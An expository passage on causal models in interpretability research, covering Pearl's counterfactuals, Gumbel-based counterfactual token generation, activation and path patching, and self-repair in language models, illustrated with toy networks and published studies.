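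In an example from the same paper, a person chooses among six positions. Positions 1 to 3 are on the left, and 4 to 6 are on the right. The odd positions give a reward of +1 and the even ones −1. If people ordinarily choose at random, a model of side and reward will predict that going left earns +1 two times out of three. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, picking any of the three left positions at random. But if the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2 and gets −1, so the model is wrong.

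The remaining options are less attractive. The paper includes a rule that gives up only D3, but only to show that such a rule exists, and the authors do not expect it to be useful. Giving up only D4 makes it possible to refute only models in which at least one pair of variables has no arrow between them. Omar's two models each have a single pair of variables with an arrow between them, so neither can be refuted this way.

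### Activations and concepts

Woodward accepts that his definition uses causal ideas and so cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but he argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is not viciously circular. To decide whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, we need to know what causes I and whether I affects Y by a route that bypasses X, but not whether X affects Y. We can then test this by seeing whether Y changes along with X. He adds that people do learn about causes from experiments, which would be hard to explain if they needed to know the answer first. The definition also has substance, because it conflicts with rival theories. It allows a gardener's failure to water a plant to be a cause of the plant's death, whereas a theory that requires a transfer of energy or momentum from cause to effect does not.

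This is a good reply when we have the other causal knowledge it relies on. Omar would need to know whether his action affected A by a route that did not go through B, and he cannot learn this from measurements of A and B alone. If he ran another experiment to find out, he would face the same question about his action in that experiment. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald note this regress in Woodward's definition and credit the point to earlier work by Michael Baumgartner and Isabelle Drouet.

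For a network's activations, the regress stops at the code. The three authors regard neural networks as an exception because people build them as causal models, their wiring gives the graph, and what counts as an intervention on a neuron seems unambiguous. Even the circular interpretation is harmless here, because we already have a reason to prefer one model over the others that would also satisfy it.

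In the small network, an experimenter can read A after do(B = 6) to confirm that it has not changed, and can inspect the edit to confirm that it writes only to B. Neither check uses the value of Y, so a prediction about Y can still fail.

Jørgensen and colleagues' argument seems to imply a similar one about concepts that researchers propose to explain a network, though they do not make it themselves. Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model contains two concepts, the mention of a demographic group (G) and the toxicity of the request (T), and that G is a parent of T. The researcher finds a direction in the activations for each concept, sets T to a high value in several different ways, and measures G after each edit. G changes after some edits but not others. A change could mean that T is actually a parent of G, or that the edit altered G directly, perhaps because the two directions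 overlap.

A researcher might discard every edit that changed G, on the grounds that an intervention on T must not change T's parents. The remaining edits would then all agree with G → T, even if T actually causes G. Sofia made the same mistake. The researcher can tell from the code exactly which activations an edit changed, but not which of them make up G.

The order of the layers only partly ensures that an edit to T leaves G undisturbed. An edit to T at layer 10 cannot change a reading of G at layer 5. But the residual stream at layer 10 may hold a copy of G that later components use, and the edit may alter that copy. The researcher is also guessing whether the copy counts as part of G.

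The hypothesis G → T can fail the test if a researcher chooses the layer, direction and size of the edit before looking at G, and then counts every edit that fits that description. It might still fail because the edit was imprecise, rather than because the arrow is wrong. The choice of edit also matters, as the choice of position did, because many different activation vectors could count as "high toxicity". Two natural choices are the average activation over toxic prompts and the smallest change that makes a probe detect toxicity, and later layers may respond to them differently.

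Interventions on a whole model raise the same difficulty, and Jørgensen and his coauthors discuss this case for language models. To make a model more honest, someone might train it on human ratings of its answers, or use constitutional AI, in which a model's feedback, guided by written principles, replaces some of the human ratings. Researchers have no shared convention for whether the two methods count as the same intervention on honesty. A causal theory of the model's behaviour would have to settle that, for instance by specifying which of the model's other attributes the training may change.

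## How counterfactuals follow from interventions

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in one particular case if some variable had been different. To work it out, we need to know how the system behaves and what was peculiar to that case. *CasualSynth* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, restates Pearl's definition of the counterfactual value of Y as the value we get by solving the model after do(X = x) with the exogenous variables at the values they actually had. It adds that the answer holds only under the model we are using.

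### Abduction, action, prediction

We can't usually see the exogenous values, so Pearl's procedure starts by inferring them:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous values from what happened.
2. Action: apply the intervention to the model.
3. Prediction: recompute the other variables with the inferred values in place.

The small network has no hidden values to infer, but we can give it one by adding a disturbance U that averages zero:

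- A := x
- B := 2A + U
- Y := A + B

In one run, A is 1 and B is 3, so Y is 4. To find what Y would have been if A had been 2, we first use B = 2A + U to recover U from this run, which gives U = 3 − 2 = 1. Applying do(A = 2) and keeping U at 1 then gives B = 5 and Y = 7.

Under the intervention do(A = 2) alone, B averages 4 and Y averages 6 over many runs. The counterfactual answer is higher by 1 because it also uses the fact that U was 1 in this run.

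The evidence often leaves several values of U possible. Suppose U is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we know only that A was 1 and that Y was at least 3. Then U was 0 or 1 with equal probability. If A had been 2, Y would have been 6 or 7, also with equal probability. Bynum and colleagues describe abduction as replacing the ordinary distribution of the exogenous variables with their distribution given the evidence. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an intervention.

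If we do this for every possible case and average the answers, we should get the intervention's prediction. Here the three values of U give 5, 6 and 7, which average 6. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) treat this as a condition that any sound method for computing counterfactuals must meet.

Abduction also depends on knowing the functions. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), which trains models to complete counterfactual examples, uses the equation Y := βX + U. Abduction finds U by subtracting βX from Y, so a wrong β gives a wrong U, and the error carries into the prediction.

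### Two models that agree on every intervention

Experiments may not reveal the right functions, no matter how many we run. For example, let X be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and U a fair coin toss that nobody sees. In one model, Y := U, so the drug does nothing. In the other, Y := X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ, so the drug cures half the patients and harms the other half.

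| Model | Treatment | Y if U = 0 | Y if U = 1 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y := U | X = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y := U | X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y := X xor U | X = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y := X xor U | X = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Half of the patients recover in every row, so a randomised trial of any size gives the same result under both models. But the models differ on what would have happened without the drug to a patient who took it and recovered. Under Y := U, the coin must have been 1, and the patient would still have recovered. Under Y := X xor U, the coin must have been 0, and the patient would not have recovered.

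The trial can't separate the models because nobody can both treat a patient and withhold the treatment from the same patient with the same coin flip. If X and Y were variables in a computer program, we could save the result of the coin flip, run the program again with X = 0, and see which model was right. Interventional data alone can be enough when no randomness is left over. If every treated patient recovered and no untreated patient did, we would know that each treated patient needed the drug to recover.

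Pearl's causal ladder sorts questions into three rungs, with association at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. In the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, whether certain activations predict refusals is a question of association, and whether changing them affects refusals is a question of intervention. A counterfactual question would be what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had drawn a harmful answer.

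Evidence from one rung is generally not enough to answer questions on the next. The barometer example showed this for association and intervention, and the coin example shows it for intervention and counterfactuals. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, add that a causal graph alone is not enough to answer counterfactual questions, because it records which variables depend on which but not the functions that connect them.

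### Can we just run the network again?

Activation patching overwrites an activation in one run with its value from another. Joshi and colleagues classify its results as interventional evidence. They argue that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have output if its layer 5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Abduction would identify whatever else about the run led to "Paris", action would overwrite layer 5, and prediction would run the later layers with those other factors unchanged. They say that patching performs only the action, because the researcher lacks the structural model that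 the other two steps need.

For activations, though, the researcher does have a structural model, which is the network's code and weights. If the forward pass uses no random numbers, the prompt is the only exogenous variable, so abduction just means looking up the prompt. The researcher can then carry out the prediction step by running the network on that prompt with the intervention applied, and observe the counterfactual outcome directly. In the original small network with x = 1, running it with do(B = 6) gives Y = 7, which is what Y would have been in that run had B been 6.

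The two sides disagree because they have different variables in mind. Someone who proposes a rerun is thinking of the prompt, the activations and the next-token probabilities. Joshi and colleagues are thinking of latent variables such as honesty or location, and want a model of how these interact. Overwriting layer 5 with its values for the Colosseum changes everything the layer carries, which may include the building's type and age as well as its city. If the model then outputs "Rome", we have learned a counterfactual fact about layer 5, but not yet one about the concept of location. For that, we would also need to identify the part of the activations that stands for location, which is a task for methods that try to recover unobserved variables.

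The warning is right about concepts but too strong about activations. The Eiffel Tower question is about a layer, so we can answer it by rerunning the network. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this, since they list the question of when patching and counterfactual conditioning coincide in transformers as open.

An average can also conceal effects on individual prompts. If a patch causes refusals on half the prompts that the model used to answer, and removes the same number of refusals on other prompts, the average effect is zero, as it was in the drug trial. But the experimenter has the results with and without the patch for every prompt, and can compare them to find these effects.

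### A pilot study of how papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers under human supervision. It assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. Linear probes, for instance, are on the bottom rung, and patching is on the middle one. Words such as "encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" put a claim's wording on the top rung. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

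Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung in 76 claims, typically where patching was described in the language of mechanisms, and two rungs in the other 23. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims from a shared codebook. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had decided in advance to require an alpha above 0.6. It was 0.66 for the rung of the method but only 0.56 for the rung of the wording, and all seven models assigned the wording to the same rung for just 34% of the claims. The share of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. When Opus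 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, its share fell from 53.5% to 41.9%.

Humans checked only 43 claims from 12 papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, because the models were all trained on text from the same field and may share its habits.

The coding rules raise the figure too. A hedged claim such as "may encode" counts as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim that no other circuit exists, even where the phrase may just mean the circuit the researchers found. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap depends only on these rules lowers the rate to 47%. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as counterfactual in its codebook but as associational in the checklist it offers to other researchers. The study therefore supports the view that the field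 uses causal words loosely, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many claims are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues say it shouldn't be read that way.

### When the output is sampled text

A plain rerun is no longer enough when we ask what text a model would have written after an edit. For each position, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and a sampler uses them to draw one token at random. The randomness in that draw is exogenous noise, so the new probabilities alone don't determine which token the sampler would have drawn after the edit.

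Consider a sampler that draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it. An edit to the model changes the probabilities of three colours:

| Token | Probability before | Interval before | Probability after | Interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 |
| blue | 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| green | 0.30 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 to 1 |

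If the number was 0.6, the model wrote "blue" but would have written "green" after the edit. This is odd because the edit made "blue" more likely and didn't raise the probability of "green" relative to it.

The Gumbel-max construction samples in a different way. It adds a separate random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the v with the largest (logit of v + noise of v)

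The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. In the example, "blue" beat "green" before the edit. The edit raises both probabilities by the same factor, so "blue" still beats "green", and "red" falls further behind, so the answer stays "blue". The sampler switches to another token only if the edit multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than it does the original token's, a property that Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) call counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*.

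Like the two models of the drug, the two samplers agree on the probabilities before and after every edit but disagree about the individual case. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version by citing its precedent in Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of how people choose between options. Chatzi and colleagues mention later work by Haugh and Singal arguing that stability is appropriate only in some applications. If a program actually uses Gumbel noise, though, nobody needs these arguments to choose between the samplers, because the noise is part of the program.

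#### Replaying noise and inferring it

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, then replay the same noise after editing the text. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and let the model rewrite the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, but the ending still changed from Lyra losing everything to Maeve getting her lost love back. In 4,000 edited answers to ordinary questions, replaying the noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh sampling did, for both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct.

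If nobody saved the noise, we have to infer it from the text, which doesn't determine it exactly. Suppose that "Paris" has a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 1, and that an edit swaps these logits. The unedited model writes "Paris" 73% of the time, and the edited model does so 27% of the time. If we saw the unedited model write "Paris", we know only that the noise for "Paris" minus the noise for "Rome" was more than −1. The edited model would also have written "Paris" if the difference was more than 1, which is true in 27 out of every 73 such cases, or 37%. Seeing the unedited model write "Paris" therefore raises the probability that the edited model would have written it from 27% to 37%.

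Ravfogel and colleagues do this for whole texts. For each token in the text, they draw a winning total at random and lower totals for all the other tokens. They subtract the logits from these totals to get one possible set of noise values, then add this noise to the edited model's logits.

They used the method to look for side effects. One edit changed the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. This edit and a similar one about koalas changed about 10% to 15% of the text in 500 unrelated sentences, each begun with the opening words of a random Wikipedia sentence. The other methods they tried, including steering and instruction tuning, were less precise. Some of this change is indirect, because once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text.

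They also took 75 sentences that the original model had written about the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed the museum in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one case, for example, the museum's founder went from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

#### Later work

Language models now often act on other systems, which have noise of their own. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study a model that configures a mobile phone network on request. They replay the language model's noise, which they know, and use a simulator to infer the network's noise. They took the true counterfactual to be a rerun of a more detailed network emulator with the same random seed and a changed request. Over 100 test cases, their method had an average error of 0.15 for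 data throughput. Submitting the changed request to the detailed emulator without reusing the seed had an error of 0.28 because it drew new noise, even though the emulator was the better model of the network.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) start from essays written by students rather than sampled from a language model. They infer noise that would have led a language model to produce each essay, then replay it with a prompt that specifies a higher or lower score. A multiplier on the noise controls how closely the new essay follows the original. On one dataset, agreement between the intended scores and an automatic marker's scores was 0.67, against 0.33 for the best of the other methods, although one other method stayed closer to the original essays. The new essays are useful for teaching, but they don't show what the student would have written, because the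 noise belongs to the language model that stands in for the student. Also, with a multiplier other than 1, the replay no longer follows Pearl's recipe.

Pona and colleagues object to working with tokens at all. In a text game, for example, a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise from the first scene favours "2" because the model picked "2" there, although the cautious choice now has a different number. They instead classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and do the abduction on those classes.

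In one test, they steered GPT2-XL from writing biographies of men to writing biographies of women. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token method and in 4% with theirs. This difference is not surprising, because their method conditions on the profession. They acknowledge that it also bypasses the way the model picks tokens. Replaying the saved noise gives the right answer to a question about what this program would have printed, even if that answer looks strange. Their method suits questions about how an agent tends to behave.

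### Nested counterfactuals

Some questions combine two counterfactual situations. One is how much of A's effect on Y in the original small network is direct and how much goes through B. Pearl answered this question in his 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* by letting one variable take the value it would have had in a different situation.

Take x = 1, so that A = 1, B = 2 and Y = 3, and consider changing A to 2:

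- The total effect lets B respond. B becomes 4 and Y becomes 6, an effect of 3.
- The natural direct effect changes A but keeps B at the value it would have had without the change. With A = 2 and B = 2, Y is 4, an effect of 1.
- The natural indirect effect leaves A alone but gives B the value it would have had if A had changed. With A = 1 and B = 4, Y is 5, an effect of 2.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because Y is a sum. If the last function were Y := A × B, Y would rise from 2 to 8, a total effect of 6. The direct and indirect effects would each be 2, and the remaining 2 would appear only when A and B change together.

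A controlled direct effect is simpler because it fixes B at the same constant in every case, which do(A = 2, B = 2) can express. In a natural effect, B's value differs from case to case. With the noisy version B := 2A + U, B must be set to 2 + U, which varies between runs, so no single constant works. Bynum and colleagues note that the do-operator can't express path-specific effects, which use such case-specific values to measure influence along chosen paths.

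In a network, we can save the value of B in one run and write it into another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* measured these effects for neurons in this way. Nobody can do the equivalent in a medical study, which would mean giving a patient a drug while holding the patient's blood pressure at whatever it would have been without the drug.

Chatzi and colleagues made a similar comparison with text. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records for 114 people, with sex listed before attributes such as marital status and occupation, and income after them. They then changed each person's sex and replayed the noise. They kept the attributes in between fixed to measure the direct effect on income, and let the model generate them again to measure the total effect. In both cases, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's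 would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. The total effect varied more from person to person. These effects were not visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

Every counterfactual so far has changed a variable by breaking its mechanism. People often reason differently. Someone who says "had the barometer been low, there would have been a storm" means that the air pressure would have been different, not that somebody would have forced the needle down. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes this second kind of reasoning by leaving all the functions in place and changing the exogenous values instead.

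In the original small network with x = 1, backtracking to B = 6 means changing the input to 3. Y would then have been 9, the same value as when we observed B = 6, rather than 7, its value under do(B = 6).

With more than one exogenous variable, backtracking has several possible answers. In the noisy version, take again the run with x = 1, U = 1 and B = 3. Any of these changes would have made B equal 6:

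| x | U | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

We need a rule for choosing among them. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers use a probability distribution over the alternative exogenous values, given the actual ones. This distribution can favour the alternatives closest to what happened. The functions don't determine it, so whoever asks the question has to specify it.

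For a network without random noise, backtracking means finding a different prompt that leads the network itself to compute the new value. Suppose a model refuses an abusive request, and we ask whether it would have complied if its internal measure of toxicity had been low. Overwriting the activations leaves the abusive prompt in place, so later layers may still detect the abuse by another route. Rewriting the request politely avoids that conflict because the network computes every activation from a real prompt. But the new wording may also drop the mention of a demographic group, and if the model now complies, either change could be the reason.

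## Overwriting activations in the network's own graph

A forward pass is one run of a network from prompt to output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a structural causal model whose causal graph is the network's computational graph. To carry out do(X = x) on an activation X, a researcher runs the network until it has computed X, replaces its value with x, and lets the run continue.

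Overwriting an activation X with a value x meets all three requirements of the do-operator. X's parents keep their values because the network has already computed them from the same prompt and does not compute them again. X no longer depends on its parents because every later step receives x, whatever X's old function returned. The other functions stay the same because the edit changes no weights and no other code. Later components may return different values, but only because their inputs have changed.

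A programming mistake can still break these conditions. For example, if the program stores X and one of its parents in the same block of memory, writing to X also overwrites the parent.

An edit never affects earlier tokens. If we overwrite the residual stream at the tenth token after layer 5, the change can reach later tokens only from layer 6 on, through attention heads.

To show how an edit spreads, the small network needs a second layer:

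- A := x (the embedding)
- B := 2A (what layer 1 adds)
- S := A + B (the stream after layer 1)
- C := 10S (what layer 2 adds)
- Y := S + C (the final stream)

With x = 1, the values are A = 1, B = 2, S = 3, C = 30 and Y = 33. Under do(B = 4), A is still 1, and the unchanged functions give S = 5, C = 50 and Y = 55.

### Which variables count as parents

In this list C has one parent, S. We could also leave S out and write C := 10(A + B), which gives C two parents, A and B, even though the code is the same. The parents differ because a parent of C must be able to change C while all the other variables in the model stay fixed. Changing A or B can't change C while S is fixed, so they are parents of C only if S is left out of the model.

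| Variables in the graph | Example | Its parents |
|---|---|---|
| component outputs | C | A and B |
| component outputs and stream states | C | S |
| stream states only | Y, which is now 11S | S |
| connections between components | the copy of B that reaches C | B |

The numbers are much larger in a real model such as GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. If the variables are component outputs, a head in the tenth layer can have 118 parents at each token position it attends to: 108 earlier heads, nine feedforward parts and the embedding. If the variables are stream states, its only parent at each of those positions is the stream entering its layer.

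The choice of graph also determines what kind of intervention an edit is. In the graph with stream states, do(S = 5) is a hard intervention on one variable and leaves its parents at A = 1 and B = 2. The graph of component outputs has no variable S, so there the same edit makes layer 2 behave as if A and B added up to 5, although they still add up to 3.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching takes the new value from a run on another prompt. With x = 2, the two-layer network gives B = 4. Writing this 4 into the run with x = 1 is the intervention do(B = 4), and it raises Y from 33 to 55. This increase of 22 combines B's direct effect on Y with its effect through C.

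Path patching separates them by changing what one downstream component receives from B and leaving B's other connections as they were:

| Edit to the run with x = 1 | B as C receives it | B as added directly to Y | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 30 | 33 |
| activation patching | 4 | 4 | 50 | 55 |
| path patching, B to C | 4 | 2 | 50 | 53 |
| path patching, B to Y | 2 | 4 | 30 | 35 |

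No single value of B produces either of the last two rows, so path patching is not an intervention on B. It becomes an ordinary hard intervention if we give each connection its own variable and set only one of them.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique for attention heads. To patch the path from one head to a later component, they proceed as follows:

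1. Run the original prompt and a new prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head at its value from the new prompt and all other heads at their original values. Record what the receiving component computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiving component set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

During the second step they recompute the feedforward parts, so a "direct" effect in their results doesn't pass through another head but may pass through several feedforward parts. Holding those fixed as well could give a different direct effect for the same head.

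*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the method into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. The general version works for any number of paths in any computational graph, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). The survey also covers attribution patching, which uses two forward passes and one backward pass instead of a separate run for each component. It estimates each component's effect from the slope of the output at the original activation.

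Attribution patching is fast, but it estimates the effect of an intervention without performing it. Suppose the output is B − 3 when B is above 3, and 0 otherwise. At B = 2 the slope is 0, so the method would predict no effect from changing B to 4, but patching B would raise the output to 1. A researcher can use the estimates to choose candidates and then patch them.

### Changing the prompt, the weights or several layers

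Changing the prompt from x = 1 to x = 2 would also make B equal 4, as would keeping x = 1 and changing layer 1's weight so that B := 4A.

| Edit | B and Y when x starts at 1 | B and Y when x starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 and 33 | 4 and 66 |
| change the prompt to x = 2 | 4 and 66 | 4 and 66 |
| do(B = 4) | 4 and 55 | 4 and 66 |
| change the weight, B := 4A | 4 and 55 | 8 and 110 |

Changing the prompt is a valid intervention on the prompt but not on B, because it also changes B's parent A. In a language model, replacing a word changes the embedding at its position and can change any later activation at that position or the ones after it.

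The weight change is a soft intervention on B. It replaces B's function for all inputs, so it matches do(B = 4) for x = 1 but not for x = 2. In a transformer, changing a head's weights also intervenes on many variables at once, because the head uses the same weights at every token position.

Patching results may therefore be a poor guide to where to edit weights. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites Hase et al. (2023), who found that the components with the largest effects under intervention were not the best places to edit.

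Steering builds the new function from the old one, as does overwriting one direction of an activation while keeping the rest. Geiger and colleagues call a rule that turns old functions into new ones an interventional. They introduced interventionals because replacing a whole function cannot isolate a quantity that is spread over several activations.

Steering at several layers needs more care because earlier edits can change the inputs to later layers. Suppose a researcher adds 2 to B and 5 to C with x = 1. The edit to B raises S from 3 to 5 before layer 2 runs, so C's original function returns 50, and C becomes 55. If the researcher had instead saved C = 30 from an unedited run and written in 35, the second edit would have erased the first edit's effect on C. Y is 60 in the first case and 40 in the second. Both are valid joint interventions on B and C, but neither leaves C's parent at its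 value before steering. Adding the same vector to the stream at five layers also leaves five copies there, unless later components remove some of it.

A language model adds each new token to its input before computing the next one, so an edit that changes a token also changes the embedding at the next position. If the researcher repeats the edit there, the target's parents may have different values than they would in the unedited text. The edit meets Pearl's conditions within the first forward pass. Over the whole generation, it is an intervention on a longer graph that includes the sampled tokens as variables.

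Feeding in the tokens from the unedited run isolates the effect that does not go through the generated text, which is a direct effect with the text as mediator. Many programs also save the results of attention calculations for earlier positions. If someone edits an activation while the model reads the prompt and then turns the edit off, these saved results still carry the edit's effects into later tokens, whereas a program that recomputed everything would lose them.

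### Gender bias and indirect objects in GPT-2

Two early studies of GPT-2 established much of this method. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* put 169 professions into 17 sentence templates, giving 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". It measured bias as the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the more stereotypical one. For this prompt, the probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. This do-operation acts on the prompt and removes the profession as well as changing the gender.

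They then measured the natural indirect effect through chosen neurons by setting them to the values they took under the changed prompt. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. In a separate test on pronouns, 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of all the heads together. The other 134 may still have effects, because many heads reduced the effect and could cancel others that increased it.

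The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. The researchers concluded that the neurons reinforce one another. But their measure is based on ratios, so it could produce such a gap even if the neurons didn't reinforce one another. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, each would have an effect of 0.6, for a sum of 6, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of about 109. The researchers report that their findings hold for other measures.

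Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a whole behaviour. They gave GPT-2 small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. For patching, they took activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

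Working backwards from the output, they first used path patching to find three "name mover" heads, which attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. They then found four heads that make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, John. Patching these four from sentences in which the information about John's position was reversed changed the average score from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now tended to make "John" more likely than "Mary". Earlier heads detect that a name has occurred twice.

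The resulting circuit contains 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the original score. They also used the circuit to predict that the model would do worse when a sentence mentions Mary twice as well, because detecting repeats should no longer help. The model preferred "John" on 23% of such sentences. A third mention of John had no such effect.

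A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares them. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were random or formed one functional group. But a search for difficult cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's scores up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit is incomplete. Joshi and colleagues say that this kind of circuit discovery establishes an effect for the chosen ablation, not a unique location for the behaviour.

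Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small. This may be compatible with the earlier 99.3%, which was measured by comparing only the two names, even if the model gave some other word a higher probability. More recent work has mainly sped up the search for circuits and changed how researchers interpret ablations, for reasons Wang and colleagues had already begun to notice.

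### Backup components and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers together, the score fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and could therefore train it to work with components missing.

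McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. For 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely next token, and then how much ablating the layer lowered that logit. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, such responses restored about 70% of the lost logit on average.

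Part of this came from late feedforward parts that normally push the leading token down. When an ablation made that token less likely, they pushed it down less. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two mechanisms with a toy model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. Here u is 5:

| Function f | x, f, y normally | x, f, y after do(x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| backup: 0 if x equals u, otherwise u | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5 |
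| erasure: −x | 5, −5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In both rows, the ablation has no effect on y. Had f stayed at its original value, y would have fallen by 5.

Despite its name, self-repair leaves the network's other functions unchanged, as the do-operator requires. After the edit, f has the same formula and returns a new value only because x is different. The backup heads in GPT-2 also keep their weights. A weight edit or further training, by contrast, can change what a component returns for the same inputs. To measure how much an unaltered component compensates, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding that component at its original value.

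Later work found self-repair well beyond these tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

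Possibly 30% of it came from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, r = 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is less than half of the drop in direct effect, even though no later attention head or feedforward layer has changed its output.

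Layers partly compensate for one another even when nobody edits anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they intervened on a layer, the next layer adjusted its correction to the strength of that layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also changes the next layer's correction. GPT-2, the model used in both early studies, does not show this pattern.

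### Redundant causes and broken chains

Ablating an important component can have little effect because of backup. Mueller discusses another reason, overdetermination, in which two causes are active together and either alone would be enough to produce the effect. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once, stopping one of them would not save the bottle.

In the next table, M and N are components and Y is 1 if either is 1. In the overdetermined case, both are normally 1. In the backup case, N is 1 only when M is 0.

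| Intervention | M, N, Y if overdetermined | M, N, Y with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| do(M = 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| do(N = 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| do(M = 0, N = 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

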